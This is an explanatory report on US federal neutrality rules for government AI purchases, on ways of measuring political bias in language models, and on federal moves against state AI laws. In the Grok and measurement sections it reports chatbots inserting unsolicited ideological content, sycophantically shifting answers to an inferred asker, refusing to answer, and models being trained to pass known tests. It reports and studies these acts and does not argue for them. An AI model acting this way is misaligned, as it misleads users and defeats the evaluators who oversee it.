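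The guidance also went to organisations such as Cyber Command and Special Operations Command, which use ordinary office software as well as systems for military operations. M-26-04 exempts national security systems, so the templates are probably compulsory for the office software and optional for the operational systems. The Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, makes the same distinction in its own policy.

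Exempt military systems may still face a separate ideological test that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already set. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy in which Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He gave the department's AI office 90 days to make benchmarks for "model objectivity" a primary criterion in buying AI. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* agreed that military AI needs to be accurate, but asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to hit first. A benchmark is much less useful for testing judgments on which experienced officers disagree than for testing facts such as a missile's range.

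### What agencies can do, and what they have done

The purchasing policies that agencies had to update by March 2026 vary widely. The Energy Department has the most detailed penalties. It first sends the contractor a written notice and sets a deadline for fixing the problem at the contractor's expense. If that fails, it can withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the company's performance history or terminate the contract. The department also makes compliance a "material" condition of payment, so a company that knowingly makes a false claim about its compliance can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

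The Energy Department's policy currently excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run its national laboratories. It also applies only where AI is a predominant part of the purchase.

At the Interior Department, buyers should, where feasible, test AI products before choosing one, and vendors should return to an earlier version if an update falls below the required standard (McInerny and Brandon). The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote five contract clauses, on privacy and data, transparency, dependence on a single vendor, ongoing testing, and high-impact AI. HUD cites the Unbiased AI Principles as a reason for the clauses, but none of them is mainly about neutrality.

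These policies and the trade press reports on the GSA and Pentagon rules contain no example of an agency refusing, changing or ending a contract because a model was politically biased. This is weak evidence that no agency has acted, because an agency can choose another bidder or ask a vendor to rewrite a system prompt without announcing it. It can also end most contracts for its own convenience, without proving a breach. And GSA's clause had been mandatory for less than seven weeks by early December. The government's best-known break with an AI supplier, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, was about limits on how the military could use the model, not political bias.

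### Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok is the obvious test of whether officials would apply the principles to a company with friends in the administration. In May 2025 Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The antisemitic posts followed in July. If "unsolicited ideological content" means anything, it covers the May episode, which also shows that the phrase need not apply only to left-leaning answers.

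Neither episode kept Grok out of government. Days after the July posts, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Wired reported in August that GSA had dropped xAI from a planned announcement after the posts. It later reported that the White House had told the agency to put Grok back on its product list. In September GSA announced that agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents each under an agreement lasting until March 2027. In January 2026 Hegseth said that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks.

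This record doesn't prove that officials excused a breach. The 2025 agreements predated M-26-04, so the new contract terms did not yet apply, and xAI had changed Grok's instructions by then. But the September agreement came two months after Trump signed the neutrality order. If Wired's account is right, the White House overruled GSA staff who hesitated over Grok. That makes it harder to believe officials would treat every vendor's failures alike.

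### Self-assessment and old contracts

Vendors supply most of the evidence about themselves, which leaves this system open to criticism. Under the Energy Department's clause, the contractor tests its own model for bias, checks every year that it still complies, and gives the department a summary if asked. A company has little reason to look hard for a fault that could make it lose a contract. GSA's right to run its own tests partly addresses this problem, but only if agencies have the staff and the tests to use it.

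The reply is that light paperwork keeps the government from dictating answers. If officials graded a chatbot's answers, they would have to decide what it should say about abortion, and every vendor would have a reason to train its model towards the government's preferred answer. Officials can read a model card without making that decision. Anex-Ries's view that GSA's shorter text is harder to misuse supports this reply, even though it comes from an organisation critical of Trump's order.

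The reply is persuasive about grading opinions but less so about hidden instructions. An agency can read a system prompt, or have an outside laboratory rerun the vendor's tests, without deciding which political answer is correct. Both steps would make self-assessment more credible with fairly little harm to free expression. Reading the system prompt is currently optional under M-26-04.

Older contracts get even less scrutiny, because agencies must add the principles to them only where practicable, and GSA lets the contracting officer decide whether to add its own clause. Changing a signed contract usually requires the vendor's consent and may cost money. But a contract signed before December 2025 can run for years before an agency has to decide whether to extend it. The Grok agreement expires in March 2027, and a renewal would be an early test of whether GSA applies its new terms to a model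 known to have produced inflammatory political output.

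## Can political neutrality in a model be measured?

The government can now test the models it buys for "unsolicited ideological content", but neither Trump's order nor M-26-04 sets a passing score. Results depend heavily on the test. In 2026, testers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated opposing requests alike 90% of the time, that 80% of its answers gave only left-leaning arguments, and that under other conditions only 16% did. All three figures may well be accurate, because each measures a different thing people mean by neutrality.

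### Questionnaires

The oldest method is to give a model a political quiz written for people. In the best known, the Political Compass Test, the respondent agrees or disagrees with 62 statements and gets a position on an economic axis and a social one. From 2023 on, researchers who gave chatbots such quizzes repeatedly found that the chatbots' answers were left of centre and socially libertarian.

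A model's measured political position depends on how the questions are asked. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues found that answers changed when they reworded the prompts. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) adds that language and answer format can shift the result, and that the economic score is based on only 18 questions. Some models also favour an option because of its place in the list. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), answers to political surveys can become statistically random once researchers correct for this.

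A model's measured political leaning also depends on who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three questionnaires to six leading models and changed only how the asker described themselves. With no description, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan survey questions. This fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

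Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that these quizzes partly measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. The models started near the Democratic end and had little room to move further left, so the lopsided shift is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, a model that gives left-wing answers to a researcher can give right-wing answers to a Republican, so one score doesn't describe how it will respond to the public.

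Quizzes also test principles, but models may act differently on real decisions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire and found the usual lean to the left. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. Most of these models agreed most often with centrist parties. Grok voted no on 94% of the proposals, whichever side they came from, which suggests a bias against change more than against a party. The comparison covers only eight models because Gemini refused to vote 98% of the time. Refusals also undermine ordinary quizzes, as in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, where Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer.

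Questionnaires are probably better for comparing models than for placing any one model on the political spectrum. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026, cited in Barmettler) found that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing under 2%. If that holds generally, a badly worded questionnaire could still rank models in roughly the right order.

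### Ratings by people of both parties

In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked ordinary Americans to judge the political slant of LLMs. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed people pairs of answers without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning, according to Stanford's business school. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

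This is hard to dismiss as a partisan complaint because the parties agree. But readers can mistake an unwelcome fact for slant, and an answer without slant can still be useless, as a refusal is.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines neutrality in a way that deals with refusals. On an issue with two sides, each side gives a response an average approval score between 0 and 1. A response is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other response would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral response is the one on this frontier where the two scores are closest. A refusal that both sides dislike equally is balanced but not on the frontier, so it isn't neutral.

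The researchers tested the idea with 7,434 Americans, 20 issues and 200 prompts adapted from Reddit posts. By default, GPT-5.4 scored 0.72 with the liberal side and 0.60 with the conservative side. Claude, Gemini and Llama also scored higher with the liberal side, but by smaller margins. Grok was almost balanced, at 0.61 and 0.60, but it reached the frontier on only 5% of issues, so other responses usually pleased both sides more. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to write one short paragraph for each side, it scored 0.69 and 0.68.

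People who disagree about an issue can often approve of the same answer, but not always. On abortion, conservatives approved of the balanced response much less than of one that took their side. One participant objected that school vouchers did not have two sides. The method is also expensive, because each new version of a model needs new ratings.

### A disputed newspaper test

In June 2026, the Washington Post put questions from the Westwood study to six models and told them to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter marked each answer as left-leaning, right-leaning or both. Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings.

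*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun that removed the Post's restrictions one at a time.

| Set-up | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Rerun without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
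| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row leaves out questions on which few Republicans hold the position the Post had coded as right-leaning, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

The rerun does not show that GPT-5.5 is politically neutral, because an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. Under stricter scoring, 72.6% of the model's answers to the remaining questions showed at least some preference for the left.

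The Post asked every question five times and got fairly stable results, so its figure is a consistent measure of very short answers. Most people don't ask ChatGPT for such short answers, but a government chatbot told to be brief and plain might be closer to the Post's set-up than to the rerun's.

### How developers test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. A grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones, whose worst scores were 0.138 for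 o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Scores were highest on emotionally charged prompts, and charged liberal prompts raised them more than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The total includes recipes and computer code, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, objected that OpenAI had measured only the five factors it chose. The group cited an American Enterprise Institute finding that ChatGPT favours left-leaning think tanks over right-leaning ones.

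Anthropic uses paired prompts, the method that M-26-04 mentions. Each pair consists of two requests for the same task, written from opposing political positions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) reports results from 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic ran Gemini and GPT-5 without system prompts and the others with them, and warned that such differences could affect the results.

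In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), mostly from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reran Anthropic's test on newer models. They also built a test of framing that pairs subjects such as socialism and capitalism and has a grader look for unequal treatment, such as caveats on only one side. The table compares both results with the Post's, using figures from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Higher scores are better in the first two results columns and worse in the last.

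| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) | Consistent framing (Phan and colleagues) | Only left-leaning arguments (the Post) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 41% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33% | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25% | 40% |

GPT-5.5 nearly ties with Gemini on both paired tests but is far behind it on the Post's test. This can happen because a model that argues well for whichever side the user requests will pass a paired test, even if it takes the left's side whenever the user leaves the choice open. Paired prompts are therefore a good way to check whether a model serves both sides equally, but a poor way to check which side it favors by default.

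Grok's score on Anthropic's test fell from 96% for Grok 4 to 53% for Grok 4.3. The set-ups may have differed, so both scores could be correct, but an agency shouldn't assume that one version's score applies to the next.

Both companies also used their own models as graders, which may have biased the results. OpenAI had GPT-5 thinking grade OpenAI's models, and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade itself, another Claude model and four rivals' models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every AI judge ranked its own model's answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 ranks on average.

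Anthropic's grader put Gemini and Grok slightly ahead of Claude, so the results don't show crude favouritism towards its own model. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's even-handedness grades 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic also published its prompts and grading instructions, so Stray and colleagues' complaint that developers' methods are opaque applies less to Anthropic than to other developers. But two models can agree and both be wrong. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

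### One pair of prompts, from request to score

Suppose a tester asks a model, in two separate requests, for a short memo arguing that the United States should raise tariffs on steel and another arguing that it should cut them. The model writes both, and the memos are equally long and polite. The memo for cutting tariffs cites three studies of what tariffs cost car makers and builders. The memo for raising them discusses jobs and security in general terms, cites no studies and notes that many economists disagree.

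Under Anthropic's method, a grader scores three things:

1. Refusals: there are none, since the model wrote both memos.
2. Opposing perspectives: only the memo for raising tariffs acknowledges the other side.
3. Even-handedness: the grader compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two memos.

Two graders can reasonably read the instructions differently. The first fails the pair on even-handedness because one user got an argument with evidence and the other got generalities with a caveat. The second passes it because both users got the memo they asked for and the model shouldn't invent studies to even up the count.

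Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a similar disagreement between two graders, Claude and GPT-5. When GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts, it sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which both sides got helpful answers but one answer was clearly better argued. The two graders differed most when grading Llama 4.

If 10 pairs in every 100 were like the tariff memos and both graders passed the rest, the model would score 90% with the strict grader and 100% with the lenient one. That 10-point gap is wider than the one between Gemini and GPT-5 in Anthropic's published results.

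### Is full neutrality possible?

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no test could certify a model as neutral, because no neutral model can exist. Their philosophical reasons are that the centre is itself a political position, that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger, and that even the wish to be neutral assumes that tolerance and civility are good. Their technical reasons are that people with opinions write the training data and rate the answers, and that an LLM's output varies by chance, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

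They conclude that developers should approximate neutrality and list eight ways to do it. For a single answer, a model can refuse, give related facts without answering, set out every reasonable view, or take a view and label it as biased. Across a whole system, a developer can make the model answer every user the same way, make it mirror each user's politics, or publish its known leanings. Across the market, many models with different leanings can compete.

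Each option has a drawback. Refusing can leave people without information they need, such as what their rights are. Setting out every reasonable view requires deciding which views are reasonable. Mirroring each user may reinforce their existing beliefs. It is also the opposite of answering everyone alike, although both count as approximations of neutrality. Trump's order combines two of these ideas, balance and disclosure.

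The argument works well against a company that claims its model has no politics. It matters less to a buyer comparing two models for slant, and Fisher and colleagues allow that comparison because they treat neutrality as a matter of degree. Stray and colleagues also avoid much of the philosophical problem by asking what neutrality is for. If the purpose is an information source that both sides trust, researchers can measure trust without finding a position that favours nobody.

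### When the evidence favours one side

Accuracy and balance conflict when one party's claim is better supported. The LessWrong post gives climate change, vaccines and tariffs as examples. On these subjects, a model that reports expert consensus can express a position considered liberal in American politics. Accuracy can also favour the right. A model that accurately reports how few people nuclear power kills per unit of energy supports the case for nuclear power, which Republicans have favoured more than Democrats have.

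A test that rewards only two-sided answers pushes models towards false balance. In the Post's test, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquering territory to gain resources, and the scoring counted that as balance. Fisher and colleagues warn that equal treatment can make weak claims look credible, and that a developer who insists on it may have to draw on poorer information.

Accuracy can explain only part of the models' left lean. Some people defend the lean as a by-product of accuracy, and the post cites research by Fulay and colleagues (2024) in which training for truthfulness alone tended to produce a modest lean to the left. But Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions of value, asking whether people favour a carbon tax rather than whether the climate is changing, and most models' default answers still pleased liberals more.

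Separating facts from values helps. A model can report as fact that tariffs raise costs for firms that buy steel, and let the user judge whether domestic steelmaking is worth the higher costs. Both developers try to do this. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate views exist, and Anthropic wants its models to give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But someone still has to decide which questions are open, and Trump's order doesn't specify whether truth-seeking or neutrality takes priority when people disagree about that.

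### What a federal buyer can check

An agency can check quite a lot on its own by writing paired requests about the subjects its chatbot will handle and running them on the exact product it is buying, including the system prompt. People, along with models from at least two developers, can then grade the results. This would reveal large differences in service, such as a refusal for one side only. Open questions would help show a default lean, and varying the wording and the user's stated politics would show whether the result is stable.

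The agency should keep its questions private and repeat the test after every update. Phan and colleagues raised a small open-weight model's score on Anthropic's test from 82% to 98% with about 1,000 training prompts. The model improved on other measures too, so the training probably did more than teach it to pass that test, but the result shows how easily a developer who knows a test could train for it.

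Accuracy needs a separate test that uses questions with settled answers. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) presents a benchmark that tests whether a model gives different demographic groups the same facts, but a model that told everyone the same falsehood would pass.

A vendor's own score is weaker evidence because a buyer can't tell whether it describes the product being bought without seeing the test's settings and the system prompt. Agencies don't have to request these. The tests by Anthropic and by Phan and colleagues also stop after one exchange, so they don't measure how a model behaves over a long conversation.

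Trump's ban on "intentionally" encoded judgments depends on intent, which present methods cannot establish. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapt a statistical method that looks for unusual shifts in a model's answers on a topic, without access to its internals. An agency could use it to flag a case like Grok's answer on trans rights. The Decoder noted that the answer was wholly right-leaning and matched Elon Musk's public position, although Grok leans left on many other subjects. That pattern wouldn't prove anyone had planned the answer, but it would justify asking xAI for its system prompt and training guidelines.

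## Does the government reach AI content beyond its own purchases?

The Unbiased AI Principles bind companies only when they sell to federal agencies, and Trump wrote in the neutrality order that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI in the private market. Since then, his administration has challenged state laws that it thinks distort AI models' answers, tested Chinese models for propaganda and published the results, and proposed treating hidden political slant in any AI product as consumer deception. Members of Congress and a state attorney general have also demanded explanations from AI companies. Only the consumer deception proposal comes close to extending the neutrality rule to the whole market.

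### The order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, the day the budget office issued M-26-04, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he makes three complaints about state AI laws: fifty sets of rules are costly to follow, especially for start-ups; some states regulate business outside their borders; and states increasingly make companies build ideological bias into their models. His example of such bias is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he says may force models to give false results so that no protected group fares worse than another.

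A president can't cancel a state law. Only the Constitution, acts of Congress, treaties and properly authorised federal regulations override one, and Congress had already declined to act. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Trump therefore gave federal agencies tasks that rely on powers they already had:

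- The Justice Department had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that require models to "alter their truthful outputs". States on the list would lose access to part of the remaining federal broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had 90 days to explain how the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices applies to AI models, and when it overrides such laws.
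- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, starting within 90 days of Commerce's list.

The Attorney General created the task force on time, in a memo of 9 January 2026 (the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026)). But Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that neither the FTC nor Commerce had announced the work due on 11 March. Commerce's delay mattered most, because the FCC's deadline and the broadband penalty both depend on its list.

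### What counts as a truthful output?

Trump's objection makes the most sense for statements of fact. If a state law required chatbots to misreport crime figures to avoid offending a group, it would make a truthful model less truthful.

Colorado's law dealt instead with systems that help decide who gets a mortgage, a university place or a job interview. These systems typically produce a score that predicts an outcome, and the score's accuracy depends on which outcome it is supposed to predict. If an employer used to turn down good female candidates, a model trained on its past decisions can correctly predict whom it would have hired and still be wrong about who would do the job well. Correcting for that bias makes the scores better predictions of job performance. But if a lender's model correctly estimates that two groups repay loans at different rates, a lender pushed by law towards equal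 approval rates loses some accuracy in its lending decisions.

So the complaint is right about some corrections and wrong about others, and the phrase "truthful outputs" doesn't distinguish between them. The administration describes the Colorado law as a rule about content, but it was a rule about unfair treatment and didn't specify what a chatbot should say about politics.

### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

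xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, before the law was due to take effect on 30 June. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law. Sacks wrote on X that states shouldn't make models alter truthful output "to comply with DEI", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

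The Justice Department (2026) based its challenge to Colorado's AI Act on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex. The Institute for Law & AI, in its section-by-section analysis of Trump's order, had expected the task force to argue that states were interfering with interstate commerce or that federal regulations overrode their laws. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, describe two parts to the department's claim. First, a company can prevent unintended differences between groups only by taking race and sex into account, so the state is compelling it to discriminate. Second, the law exempted systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, so the state was also permitting some companies to discriminate.

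A court could accept both parts without deciding whether any model's output was true. The claim about false results appears only in the department's press statement. In that statement, Brett Shumate, the head of its Civil Division, said laws like Colorado's threaten national and economic security.

No judge has ruled on these arguments yet. Three days after the department intervened, the court paused the case at the request of all three parties. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Colorado cannot penalise violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or in the two weeks after the ruling. The order from the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gives xAI 28 days to make that request after the state finishes its rules for the law or for any replacement.

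Colorado replaced the law in May. The new one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops many of the provisions that xAI and the Justice Department had attacked. Companies must tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, explain a refusal within 30 days, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The industry had criticised the 2024 law from the start and the state had already delayed it, so the federal lawsuit probably added to existing pressure for change. Addicting Info reported in late October that the court fight over the remaining provisions was continuing.

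In November 2026 the Justice Department also announced a task force on the misuse of AI. The task force will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement and be its main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

### The FTC's proposal on hidden slant

The FTC proposed a policy statement on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. It covers both subjects Trump had assigned. The first part describes how AI companies could break federal law by slanting their products, whoever the customers are.

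Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To show deception, the FTC must show that a company said, left out or did something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out how the agency applies this to AI:

1. AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask as accurately as the technology allows.
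2. Users therefore expect a factual question to get the most accurate answer the system can give.
3. A company that secretly trains its model towards some other goal, such as correcting what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts, misleads those users.
4. The company can avoid this by telling users about the goal, but a line in the terms of service is not enough if its marketing still gives the opposite impression.

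Ordinary factual errors don't count, because they come from the limits of the technology. A company could still get into trouble for misstating how often they happen.

The FTC's approach resembles the neutrality principle in Executive Order 14319. Both target deliberate slant, and both allow it if the company is open about it. The FTC's version would apply far more broadly, though, because it covers companies that market AI to anyone. Arnold & Porter warns that a business that adapts another company's model for its own customers could also face an investigation, even if it has little control over the underlying model.

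There is a good consumer protection argument for part of this. Most people would call a chatbot deceptive if it recommended products without disclosing that their makers had paid for the mention, and a hidden political goal can mislead users in the same way. The argument would cover more than left-leaning slant. For example, it would apply to a chatbot that its developer had quietly trained to repeat the owner's opinions on immigration.

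It is difficult to decide what users expect, because few people have a clear idea of how a company balances accuracy against safety or politeness. Arnold & Porter also expect companies to object that words such as "objectivity" and "ideological objectives" have no definition. The theory could become broad. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in the Reuters article *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers may be at risk. Most users would probably welcome that training, so it is hard to see how it deceives them unless it also makes factual answers worse.

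Civil liberties groups objected to the whole approach. The Electronic Frontier Foundation asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). The FTC would presumably reply that it is policing what companies tell customers about their products, not the answers those products give. That fairly describes a case about a false advertisement, but it is less convincing when the company never made the supposed promise in words.

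### Does the proposal override state law?

The FTC's case for overriding state AI laws is weak. The FTC (2026) says that Colorado's law appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output to serve the state's ideology, and that federal law overrides it wherever the two conflict. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that a company can't defend deceptive steering by pointing to a state law that required it.

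A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could reduce its legal risk in Colorado by adjusting the rankings so that older applicants do not come out lower as a group. If it still advertises "the best match for every job", it might be deceiving employers under the FTC's theory. The company could solve the problem by printing a notice beside each ranking that explains the adjustment. It would then be obeying both laws, and federal law usually overrides state law only when the two conflict.

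The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that generally favours light regulation, made much the same point in its comments to the FTC. It said it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to also comply with the FTC Act. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* likewise argues that the statement offers an aggressive theory of deception but no real argument for overriding state laws.

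The FTC could respond that courts sometimes set aside a state law that gets in the way of a federal law's purpose, even when a company could obey both. Arnold & Porter suggest the agency might argue that laws like Colorado's push developers into changes that are hard to explain fully to users. It is also unclear whether a general notice such as "our outputs comply with anti-discrimination law" would satisfy the FTC. These problems could make disclosure awkward, but far from impossible.

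The choice of target also weakened the proposal, because by July Colorado had already repealed the rules at the centre of the dispute (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The FTC did address their replacement, arguing that developers could still be liable for discrimination their customers cause.

The proposal was open for comment until 31 July. *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, an analysis by another law firm, BCLP, describes a policy statement as normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can give. Even a final version would not create a new offence, and the FTC would have to prove deception in each case. The statement could still influence companies, because an investigation is expensive whether or not the agency wins.

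### The March 2026 framework

In his December order, Trump also told two of his advisers to draft a national AI law that would override conflicting state laws. The draft had to exempt state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, and states' own buying and use of AI. Under the last exemption, California could set political terms for the models it buys, much as Trump has for federal agencies.

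The White House published its National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* places the framework and the December order in the same campaign against state regulation. In the section on free speech, however, the White House asked Congress to restrain the federal government. Congress would bar agencies from pressuring AI companies to ban or change content for partisan or ideological reasons, and would give people a way to seek redress if officials tried.

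The proposal reflects the conservative complaint that Biden's officials pressured technology companies to suppress lawful speech. But a law worded that way would apply to Trump's officials too. A company under FTC investigation over "ideological" answers could argue that the agency was doing what the law forbade, and the FTC would have to show that it cared only about disclosure. By late October Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules.

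### Testing Chinese models for Party narratives

In the AI Action Plan, the administration asked the Center to test Chinese frontier models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. The Center published its first large evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Most of these measured ability, cost or security. On political content, the Center found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models.

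The direction of that result is easy to believe, since Chinese law requires public chatbots to follow the official line. The size is harder to interpret, because "four times as many" could mean 8 narratives in 100 against 2, or 80 against 20, which would be very different products. The language of the question also matters. The Center later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found heavy censorship in Chinese but much less in English. An American business that uses the model only in English would therefore learn little from an average across languages.

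A second problem is that a government agency decides which narratives are misleading. This is straightforward when a model denies that soldiers killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, but much harder for Taiwan's legal status, on which the US government has its own diplomatic position. The test also covers only one government's propaganda, so it can't show whether American models repeat the US government's preferred account of events. Independent researchers could resolve much of this by writing the questions and publishing them along with the grading.

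These tests don't restrict anyone. DeepSeek can ignore the findings, and Americans can still download its models. The Center gives buyers information, much as a consumer magazine does, but it belongs to a government with a stake in the result. Khanna's complaint about the halt in publication suggests that even some of Trump's opponents found the tests useful.

### Letters to AI companies

Some officials have pressured American companies without having a rule to enforce. On 13 March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, asking for their communications with the Biden administration about suppressing lawful speech in AI products. Jordan said he was investigating government pressure on companies, which is a proper subject for Congress. But a company receiving the letter would also know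 that the committee could subpoena it and that Jordan had strong views on what AI should not refuse to say.

Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, took a more direct approach. In July 2025 he wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had reportedly placed Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records on how the companies trained their models and suggested that they might have broken Missouri's consumer protection law by presenting biased answers as neutral. His argument was weak because a ranking of presidents is an opinion and, according to the report he relied on, Microsoft's Copilot had declined to give one.

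Bailey's theory was that a company deceives its customers when it implies that its chatbot is objective and the chatbot then gives a slanted answer. The FTC proposed a similar but narrower theory a year later, which requires deliberate steering and exempts ordinary errors. Still, Bailey's letters show how an official could use a broad deception theory to challenge an answer that offends a political ally.

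Pressure of this kind can work quickly. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained to Google that its Gemma model had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers by other means. The company said it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. Blackburn described the answer as part of a pattern of bias against conservatives, but a false accusation is a serious fault whatever its cause, so Google had good reason to act. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that a senator can get a company's attention than that a senator can change a model's politics.

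### Have public models changed to suit federal buyers?

A developer usually trains one model and sells it to everyone, so a change made for the government could easily reach the public. Route Fifty raised this possibility when Trump signed the neutrality order. Changes made in post-training are the most likely to reach the public, because keeping a separate version of the model for one customer is expensive. Changes to system prompts are less likely to, because a company can write a different prompt for each customer at almost no cost.

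The evidence that the government has influenced AI content beyond its own purchases is circumstantial. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of political bias in October and November 2025, a few months after Trump's order, and M-26-04 then mentioned the paired prompts that Anthropic uses. Companies that want federal business have an obvious interest in having such results to show.

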